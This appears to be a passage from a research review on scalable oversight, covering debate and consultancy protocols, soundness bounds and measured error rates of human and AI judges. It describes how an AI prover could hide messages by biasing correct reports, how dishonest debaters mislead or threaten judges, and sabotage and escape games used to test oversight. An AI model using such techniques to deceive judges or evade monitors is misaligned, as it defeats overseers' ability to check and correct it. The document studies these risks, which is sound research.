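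One of their examples is a search. In everyday terms, an assistant has to find a defective part in a warehouse where one half contains three times as many defective parts as the other. It examines parts at random and reports the first defective one. Every report is correct, but the part comes from the worse half three times out of four. After five reports from independent searches, an observer who guesses that the half named most often is the worse one will be right about 90% of the time. An assistant can also send a message of its own by deliberately favouring one half, and each part it reports will still be defective.

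In the debate about the unsafe bridge, nobody has yet asked the judge whether poor maintenance is to blame, but someone might later. The hidden aim could also be to shift the judge's beliefs towards a chosen target. Holland and colleagues mention this variant but don't analyse it.

Their remedy lets Bob challenge a steady drift in Alice's stated probabilities, but to be sure of catching smaller shifts, he must be able to challenge more rounds together. The check is guaranteed to cover shifts of at least $1/(d\sqrt W)$, where $W$ is the number of rounds he can challenge together and $1/d$ is the protocol's basic tolerance. The earlier theorem guarantees that Alice's bias hardly affects her chance of winning for shifts up to $1/(16d)$. To be sure of catching a shift of that size, Bob needs $W = 256$. An Alice who doesn't shift her probabilities then still wins a true claim with probability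 at least 3/5, while one who shifts them all by $1/(16d)$ wins with probability at most 1/150.

But the check measures the average deviation. Alice could raise the odd-numbered probabilities and lower the even-numbered ones to send one message, and do the reverse to send the other. Over any even number of rounds, these shifts would cancel out. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the strategy they studied.

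### What would restore a guarantee

One way to recover soundness is to require a minimum reliability from the judge that holds for every message, like the $c$ in Zhang and colleagues' bound of $1-c(1-q)$. The judge's average success rate can't establish this minimum.

Restricting what the prover can say makes a floor easier to establish. If the prover may only point to one of 100 entries in a schedule, overseers can test people on all 100. If it may write twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are $10^{80}$ possible messages, and overseers can test almost none of them. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar restriction to limit psychological manipulation. They think it unlikely that a single short sentence could take control of a person, so a debater restricted to short statements would need several, and the opponent could warn the judge between them. Such restrictions also limit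 what an honest prover can explain.

Another possibility is that convincing falsehoods exist but no prover can find them. Cryptographers rely on this in *arguments*, which are proof systems that are sound only against provers with limited computing power. The spot-checking protocol by Chen and colleagues is an example. Its fingerprint is shorter than the list of answers, so other lists must have the same fingerprint, and a prover who found a suitable list could cheat. The protocol is safe because finding two lists with the same fingerprint would take far more computation than anyone can carry out.

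For a human judge, the equivalent would be a $p$ so small that no prover could search through $1/p$ arguments. If only one bad argument in $10^{24}$ fooled the judge, a prover who tried a billion per second for a century would have about a 0.0003% chance of finding one. But an attacker learns nothing from a well-designed fingerprint about how close an attempt came, while a prover gets hints from a judge's reactions. A judge who says "I'm nearly convinced, but what about the cost?" has told the prover what to work on next. Cryptographers also have decades of failed attacks to support their assumptions, and there is no comparable evidence that people are hard to mislead.

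Limits on computing power also affect the honest side. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls the original assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power too strong. When both debaters have limited computing power, they face the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which an argument has flaws that neither debater can find. As Li and colleagues recount, Barnes pointed out in 2020 that the debate protocols of the time would fail in such cases. Convincing lies therefore have to be harder to find than the rebuttals, not just hard to find.

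A debate could also be sound if, for every misleading argument, the opponent can find a reply after which the judge is likely to decide correctly. Suppose the reply works at least 90% of the time against every misleading argument, independently in each judgement. The majority of eleven judgements is then wrong with probability at most 0.03%. Suppose instead that 90% is only an average, because one misleading argument in ten has no effective reply and the others always have one. A liar who searches through 22 arguments then has a 90% chance of finding one that wins every time.

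A debater who finds a lie in its opponent's argument must also convince the judge that it is a lie. Irving and colleagues consider giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The judge can't read the activations and still has to choose between two debaters who accuse each other of lying.

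Rebuttal may not work against some kinds of influence. Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater might try to bribe or threaten the judge, and that this can work if the judge believes the promise or threat, even if the debater cannot carry it out. An opponent can expose the attempt, but a frightened judge may give in anyway.

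## Measurements of human judgement: mistakes, fatigue and anchoring

Repeating a question corrects random errors, leaves systematic errors in place and can make errors caused by an argument more certain. People make all three kinds, in proportions that depend on the task. An overall error rate doesn't distinguish them, so researchers have to put the same question to several people, or to the same person twice, and compare the mistakes.

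### Error rates among people who check AI output and expert work

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 online workers check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The workers could search the web, and the researchers compared their ratings with labels from high-quality human raters. A single rating was right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict, from about 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6%. If the raters erred independently and all sentences were equally hard, a majority vote of three would be right 84.5% of the time and a majority vote of five nearly 90%.

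Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which counted ties as "inaccurate", and some from mistakes in the reference labels, which extra votes can't fix, but the gap is large. If there are some sentences that every rater misjudges, and raters err independently on the rest, the two accuracy figures imply that those sentences make up about 19% of the total, so more votes would never bring the panel much above 81%. This is only a rough estimate, because real sentences probably vary more smoothly in difficulty.

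Experts agree more often, at least on competition mathematics. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect, often with a reference solution to hand. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Dekoninck and colleagues had no separate record of which proofs were correct, so they worked out the error rate $p$ from the agreement:

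$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904,\qquad p\approx 5\%.$$

This calculation assumes that the judges err independently, which is doubtful here. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and two judges can overlook the same one. If every judge wrongly accepts the same 5% of the proofs, the same agreement figure implies that a judge is wrong about 10% of the time, because two judges who miss the same flaw count as agreeing. For much of the project, both judges could also read an AI-generated summary of possible problems in the proof. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether these summaries made the judges more likely to agree with the model that wrote them and found no significant change.

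Agreement is lower on research-level mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several graders marked AI-written answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgements. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained faulty logic. By Dekoninck and colleagues' formula, 66.7% agreement would mean each grader was wrong about 21% of the time. The main graders may have been more accurate, because they knew their own questions better than these extra graders did.

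Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human reviewers had written some of the criticisms and AI systems the others. The scientists' own expertise was the only standard of correctness. On 908 criticisms that two of them rated, they agreed 85.8% of the time about whether the criticism was correct. But they accepted most criticisms, so they would often have agreed by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

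$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.28, which puts chance agreement at about 80%. If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, then whenever one of them called a criticism wrong, the other did so only about 36% of the time.

Finding problems without help is harder than judging a problem that someone else has pointed out. A human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another reviewer of the same paper had raised. Kim and colleagues also cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. These results are an argument for protocols in which an opponent points to the flaw, although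 the judge still has to recognise it.

### Which mistakes come back

In fingerprint work, researchers can know whether two prints came from the same finger. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months without telling them that they had seen the prints before. On the original test, examiners declared a match between different fingers in 0.1% of comparisons. The 72 examiners made the opposite mistake, wrongly excluding a print, in 8.8% of same-finger comparisons.

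On the retest, the fingerprint examiners repeated none of the four false matches, but they repeated 68 of the 226 false exclusions, or 30%. About 9% would have recurred if these errors had been purely random and equally likely on every comparison, and all of them would have recurred if they had been purely systematic. The errors were therefore neither purely random nor purely systematic. In the other 158 cases, the examiner declared the correct match only 47 times, and 111 times called the comparison inconclusive or the print unusable.

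Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would repeat 19% of the false exclusions. A second, independent examination of every exclusion would therefore leave 1.7% of same-finger comparisons with an undetected false exclusion, down from 8.8%. If examiners' mistakes were independent, the figure would be about 0.8%. Having the same examiner look again months later would leave 2.7%. Examiners' ratings of difficulty were generally good predictors of where they would disagree, but not of which false exclusions would recur.

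A newer study with 156 examiners, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), found a similar pattern. Examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of same-finger pairs, and other examiners reproduced 15% of those errors but none of the false matches.

Second opinions work well in this field because most examiners get most pairs right, but they are less useful when most reviewers miss the same thing. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The researchers had planted factual mistakes or harmful omissions in four of the drafts. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), a summary for clinicians, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, and doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three quarters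 of the doctors thought the drafts were safe.

If other doctors miss such errors at the same rate, a majority of eleven would miss each one between 85% and 97% of the time. If a single objection were enough to stop the message, at least one of five doctors would catch the error between 76% and 88% of the time. But that rule would also let any one doctor hold up a good reply, and the summary has no figures on unnecessary changes.

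People and AI systems don't always fail on the same items, so combining them can help. On sentences where Jain and colleagues' model was unsure, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the model's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the model alone.

A panel of models may share even more errors than a panel of people. Reviews of *Nature* papers by different AI systems overlapped far more than reviews by different people (21.0% against 3.1%). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, using reference labels from 100 human annotators. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong about the same 51. Nine independent judges, even if each were wrong 40% of the time, would all be wrong on fewer than one question in 1,000.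 But on 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the reference label, so some of these "errors" are disagreements about ambiguous sentences.

Even small correlations between votes make large panels wasteful. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that when votes have a correlation of 0.1, the result from a thousand voters is only about as stable as that from ten independent ones.

### Fatigue, speed and practice

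Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires a minimum reliability in every round, so it matters whether reviewers get worse as a session goes on. The best-known evidence on this is disputed. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed more than 1,100 rulings by eight judges who handled parole requests in Israel. Within each session, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to almost zero, then returned to about 65% after a food break.

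Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the order of the cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, used simulations to identify another possible cause. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long shortly before a break, the cases they hear at the end of a session will mostly end in refusals, even if the judges aren't tired.

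The original figures are therefore a poor basis for estimating how quickly judgement declines. Even a real drop in favourable rulings would show that the judges were moving towards the easier decision. It would not prove that they were making more mistakes, because nobody knows which prisoners should have got parole. In oversight, when tired reviewers shift towards the easier decision, they reduce completeness if that decision is to reject and soundness if it is to approve.

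The studies of AI raters don't fill this gap. Jain and colleagues used only each person's first 28 ratings in the main test, so their results can't show whether accuracy declines over a long session. They did find that individual accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round, after more practice. But raters in the later round, including those with AI help, spent about 4.6 minutes on each sentence, compared with about 2.4 in the first round. Practice may have taught them to check more carefully, or the extra time alone may explain the gain.

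Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people questioned a language model to help them answer factual questions. Conversations that ended in a right answer took 4.5 turns on average, and those that ended in a wrong answer took 5.6, so spending longer on a question isn't always a sign of better judgement. The most likely reason for the difference is that hard questions lead both to longer conversations and to more mistakes.

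### When the judge sees the AI's answer first

The belief bias that Irving and colleagues describe concerns what a judge already thinks. An AI system's answer can create a similar problem by giving the judge something to agree with. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test of this by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

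| Radiologists | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is a simple argument-induced error, since the "argument" was a single category on a scale. Even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong, so a majority vote among them would usually increase the error rate in those cases. Experience helped a great deal, but it didn't restore the accuracy they had with correct suggestions. The researchers chose the error rate of the suggestions, 12 in 40, and readers might behave differently with a product they had used for years.

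Jain and colleagues looked at which parts of an AI system's output cause the problem. For sentences on which a fact-checking model was unsure, they showed separate groups of raters different parts of the model's output. One group saw only web search results and quotations that the model had picked out. Others also saw its reasoning, verdict, stated confidence or some combination of these.

Without help, raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences the model had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. Search results and quotations raised accuracy to 79.3% on the sentences the model had judged correctly, but left it about the same, at 64.0%, on the others. When raters also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they were right about 86% of the time where the model was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also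 made raters significantly worse where the model was wrong, while a verdict alone had no statistically significant effect on those sentences.

This suggests giving judges the evidence but withholding the conclusion. But when Jain and colleagues repeated the test with practised raters, quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy overall. An oversight team would have to keep retesting any help it gave its judges.

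Another remedy is to ask people to record their own answer first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced overreliance on AI advice. It wasn't enough in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, where 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final estimate.

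Participants became more confident in a wrong answer from GPT-4 after reading it, and more confident still after doing their own research. The research helped somewhat, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But their final accuracy was 73% in one group and 74% in the other, no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. Many said they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4 and had taken this as support for its answer. Half of the participants also had a list of research questions from GPT-4, which didn't help. For the answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

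Everyone in the experiment gave an estimate first, so it can't show whether people would have done even worse without that step. Even with it, judges who lacked the knowledge to check the answer still relied far too much on the AI system. Recchia and colleagues suspect that successful teams of people and AI systems often use a simple rule, in which the person answers the question if they know the answer and otherwise trusts the AI system. That rule can beat either party alone while the person still has knowledge that the AI system lacks, but as systems improve, following it comes to mean accepting every answer.

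### Judging one step of an argument

If whole arguments are too much for a judge, one option is to give each judge a single step of the argument. Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested this method, which they called *factored evaluation*. One person read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. That person supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. Someone else added quotations to undermine each step. The judges never saw the review. Each saw one step and estimated how likely the claim was, given the subclaims or quotations below it.

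The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgements. The longer arguments had about four steps on average, and at least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Without evidence, participants did no better than chance, guessing right on 20 of 51 claims. With evidence, they could spot some bad steps. In nine arguments for false claims, there was a step that roughly a quarter or more of its judges gave less than a 25% chance of being true. Only one argument for a true claim had such a step.

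Judges were worse at noticing what was missing from an argument. In one argument, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading, but none gave the film's politics as the reason for the excitement. Judges overlooked this gap. The opponent couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no passage in the review stated the flaw.

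Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, and most averages were above 50% even for false claims. The final verdict therefore depended heavily on how the researchers combined the estimates. They ranked the estimates for each step, took the one at a chosen percentile and compared it with a threshold.

| Percentile | Threshold | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
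|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Rejecting every claim would have given 51% correct verdicts. With seven or eight estimates per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate, so the best rule in the table relies on the most sceptical judge. The researchers also looked for good settings after seeing the data. The best setting they reported for the longer arguments accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, but they had no new arguments to test it on.

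False alarms add up when every step must pass, as in Zhang and colleagues' reviews. But not all of the rejections were the judges' fault, because mistakes by the people who wrote the arguments contributed to most of the method's rejections of true claims.

Later studies have also asked people to judge small pieces of work, which hasn't proved easy. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged one criticism at a time, with the paper available, and their agreement was only modestly above chance. Jain and colleagues' raters checked single sentences and were wrong a quarter of the time. Neither study combined the small judgements into a verdict on a long argument, so the weakness Ought found in 2020 remains largely untested with newer material.

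### Ordinary material and chosen material

All of these rates depend on the items the researchers used. Ulery and colleagues say this about their own results, which reflect a particular mix of prints and examiners. Choosing the distribution $\mu$ for a bound on human error raises the same difficulty. A debater or an AI system in training may lead judges to a very different mix of items.

The 2025 fingerprint study comes closest to a test with selected material. Its different-finger pairs came from searches of the FBI's fingerprint database, which return the prints that a computer rates as most similar. Examiners still declared false matches in only 0.2% of those comparisons, and the researchers found no evidence of an increase over the earlier study, which had used an older and less powerful search system. This is reassuring about lookalikes, but the search ranks prints only by similarity,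 whereas a prover could reuse whatever had fooled an examiner before.

The average error rate of 0.2% means there were probably about twenty false matches in the whole study, and one participant made most of them. An adversary who could choose the examiner could therefore exploit a much higher error rate.

In the other experiments, the wrong answers were mostly accidental or simply made up. Biro and colleagues planted four errors in drafts, and Dratsch and colleagues attached twelve wrong categories to mammograms. GPT-4 unintentionally gave wrong answers to 12 of Recchia and colleagues' 48 questions. Nobody had chosen those answers to be persuasive, yet people were more confident in them after 20 minutes of research.

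## Experiments on debate, consultancy and critique

Judges have more trouble with an arguer who deliberately defends a wrong answer than with one who makes an honest mistake. Since 2022, researchers have tested judges with such arguers, usually in debates or consultancies. In a *consultancy*, a single arguer defends one answer, which is right in about half the sessions, and the judge may ask questions.

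In proof-system terms, the share of honest consultants whom the judge believes is an estimate of completeness. The share of dishonest consultants whom the judge believes shows how often those particular liars get a false claim accepted. In a debate between a right and a wrong answer, every mistaken verdict both accepts a false claim and rejects a true one, so a single error rate measures both kinds of error.

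### Early experiments with hidden stories

Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave human judges hard reading-comprehension questions with one or two rounds of arguments for rival answers. These short debates did not make the judges more accurate, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

Longer, interactive debates worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters had the full text and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, many of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

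That 74% is an average over very different results for true and false claims. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, which implies that judges believed about 88% of the honest ones. When OpenAI's GPT-4 was the consultant, judges believed only 13% of its false claims and 74% of its true ones. Testing these judges with GPT-4 alone would therefore have missed that a skilled human could get them to accept three times as many false claims.

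Human consultants misled judges largely by hiding evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that passage. Debates went wrong for other reasons, which often overlapped. In 46% of the mistaken debates the honest debater didn't use important evidence, in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. How well debate protected the judge therefore depended on how good the honest debater was.

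Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. With the text still hidden from the judge, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness raised the judges' accuracy further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried tasks on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. On these tasks, judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one. Part of the earlier benefit probably came from giving the judge quotations from the hidden text. Someone overseeing an AI system may have the whole contract or program and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

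A critique is a simpler aid, a single message that names a flaw. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. They also found that larger models were better critics, but that their own work was harder to criticise. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that critics can also invent problems.

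### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science fiction debates started with no view of the answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people have strong views, COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about it and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims were true, for example that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, with reference sources to cite. Each judge answered before and after the session.

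Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The consultancy results depend heavily on whether the consultant was right and whether the judge already agreed.

| Consultant's position | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge's final answer matched the consultant's |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Agreed | 135 | 90% |
| True | Disagreed | 83 | 75% |
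| False | Agreed | 90 | 81% |
| False | Disagreed | 140 | 51% |

Overall, the judges accepted 84% of the true positions and 63% of the false ones. Before hearing the dishonest consultants, only 39% of judges had held the false answer. When a dishonest consultant contradicted a correct first answer, 60% of judges with mainstream beliefs gave it up, compared with 39% of sceptical judges.

At a 63% error rate, a majority of eleven independent judges would accept a false position 81% of the time. If 50 independent judges heard each consultant and at least 38 had to agree, they would accept 95% of true positions and only 3% of false ones. But this assumes that every false position convinces the same share of judges, and the share seems to depend on what judges already believe. In the table, false positions that judges already believed convinced 81% of them, while true positions that they didn't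 believe convinced 75%. A liar who can choose popular falsehoods could therefore convince more judges than an honest consultant defending unpopular truths, and no voting threshold would accept those truths while rejecting the falsehoods.

Judges were also overconfident after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues scored the judges' stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 in debates and 0.335 in consultancies. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

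### Ten discoveries that many people have not heard of

Carro and colleagues wanted questions on which people's beliefs were weaker and about half of them would start out wrong. They picked ten developments in science and technology:

- supersonic aircraft
- 3D-printed organs
- controlled nuclear fusion
- working quantum computers
- civilian spaceflight
- mirror-image molecules
- lab-grown embryo models
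- exascale supercomputers, which perform a billion billion calculations per second
- images of black holes
- planets around other stars

For each one, they wrote a true and a false general statement and ten pairs of more specific statements. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to believe that in the 1970s the United States only funded research into them, when in fact it banned supersonic passenger flights.

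Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The study had 507 human participants across five versions of the experiment, and each judged only one debate or consultancy. In the basic debate, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people who judged a consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

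The two groups started with different accuracy, so their changes of mind are more informative than their final scores. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. After a consultancy, people abandoned right and wrong answers at about the same rate, a little over 40%. Debate thus helped people tell which answers to give up. The difference in final accuracy (58% against 49%) could be due to chance.

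A person's general belief still mattered a great deal. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 62% to 70% among those with the right general belief and from 20% to 44% among those with the wrong one, most of whom still chose the false answer at the end.

In another version, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question on a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question. The result is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. If the improvement were real, it would suggest that a debate can correct the underlying belief as well as the single claim.

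### How far repetition would help

The table shows how often the false side won in the debates with human judges, and how many independent judges it would take for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

| Debates | False side won | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 16% | 5 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 30% | 15 |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges | 42% | about 115 |
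| Carro and colleagues, judges with the wrong general belief | 56% | no number is enough |

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that all debates are equally hard and that judges err independently. The judges in the last row share a false belief. Debate raises their accuracy, but a majority still reach the wrong answer.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three. The groups' majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by each person's stated confidence. About 59% of individual participants in the experiments that supplied these groups were right after the debate, and a majority of three independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time. The voting result is therefore consistent with independent errors, but three votes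 are too few to reveal shared ones. Splitting the groups by belief gives clearer evidence of shared errors. Groups in which most members had the right general belief reached the right verdict 83% of the time, compared with only 42% for the other groups.

Discussing the debate in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, didn't improve judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Of the judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% overall. An overseer could therefore act only on confident verdicts and send the other cases elsewhere, but that would reward an arguer for making judges confident.

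These error rates are averages, so they put no upper limit on the soundness error. A false side that wins 16% of debates could be winning about one in six on every question, or winning every time on about one question in six. Carro and colleagues similarly point out that they assigned the statements their debaters defended, so their experiment measured average performance, not performance on the worst claims an adversary could find.

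Michael and colleagues also leave open whether dishonest strategies that their student debaters didn't find could beat an honest debater every time. Reading the transcripts can't settle this, because someone would have to think of the missing strategy and guess how the judge would have reacted.

### A critic for a weaker judge

In most debate experiments, someone has to defend an answer they know to be wrong. Elasky and colleagues used a set-up closer to how developers grade AI systems in training. A stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. Another copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy baseline has no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids. Hidden tests showed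 which programs were correct, and puzzle solutions had to match the target grid exactly.

Their published counts make it possible to work out approximately what share of wrong solutions each judge accepted.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Wrong solutions accepted, no critic | Wrong solutions accepted, with critic | Right solutions accepted, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 49% | 22% | 100% |
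| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 70% | 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 61% | 33% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 42% | 42% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 38% | 43% | 88% |

In the first three pairings, the critic greatly reduced false acceptances without making the judge reject many more correct solutions. In the last two, it didn't help. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and neither in the last two, so these results can't show which matters more.

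In one of the programming tasks, a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program had to build a tree whose branch sizes add up to a requested total. For $n$ nodes the smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the program rejected only totals below $n$. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that the lower limit was wrong, the judge tried three nodes with a requested total of 3, found that the tree's real total would be 5, and rejected the program.

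The gpt-oss judge failed on an easier check. The program should have printed 1 for an input of 0 but printed 4, and the critic named that input as a problem. The judge wrote out a table in which the program had a special case for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such case, but the judge accepted it with a stated confidence of 99%. Giving this judge a certificate that was easy to check led it to check less. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

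Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges who read only its opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate on 94% to 99% of problems. If errors in the two versions were independent, verdicts on the Opus puzzles would have matched only about 68% of the time. So a judge mostly repeats its errors when it looks at the same solution again, and repeating the judgement would remove few of them. An overseer would need a critic that misses different flaws. The Opus critic agreed with about half of the wrong solutions, nearly the same share as its judge accepted.

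The size of the benefit also depends on the judge's instructions. For the larger Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic added 14 points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions. When they removed instructions telling the judge to be sceptical and build its own test cases, the gain fell to 7 points because the judge without a critic did better. All the wrong solutions were honest attempts, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence of how often the judge would accept solutions from a proposer that hides its mistakes.

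### Wider gaps in ability

Oversight has to keep working as AI systems become more capable than their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how its success changes with the gap. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. An overseer with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ with probability

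$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A player who is 400 points behind has a 9% chance of winning. Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in each of four games, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability, as estimated by Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers.

In debates on a test of common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ability made little difference. One would expect this if improving both debaters helps the honest one about as much as the liar. On one of the other three question sets, however, a more capable judge was hardly any better. In another game, a model hid a flaw in a computer program and a second model looked for it. More capable models won more often as saboteurs, mainly because more of their flaws worked, and the working flaws were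 no harder to find.

Engels and colleagues then considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. The chain succeeds only if every link holds, so its probability of success is the product of the links' probabilities. A chain of five links that each hold 95% of the time succeeds 77% of the time. With the best number of links and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for the sabotaged programs and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system.

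Debate scores higher than the other games mostly because of its rules. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, but a random player almost never wins the other games. At the estimated 51.7%, the overseer therefore learns almost nothing and would accept a false claim about 48% of the time. These estimates extrapolate from straight lines fitted to current models, which played dishonestly only because they were instructed to.

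A critic also helps a stronger judge less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with a model of the same size as the critic, the judge's macro-F1 without a critic rose from 0.69 to 0.81. With the critic it stayed at about 0.83, so the critic's contribution shrank from 14 points to 3. A judge may also be too weak to use the help. Kenton and colleagues had found that debate could lower accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is somewhere between these two cases, though their human judges, who were presumably furthest behind Claude Opus 4.5, also benefited.

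### Arguers who are allowed to agree

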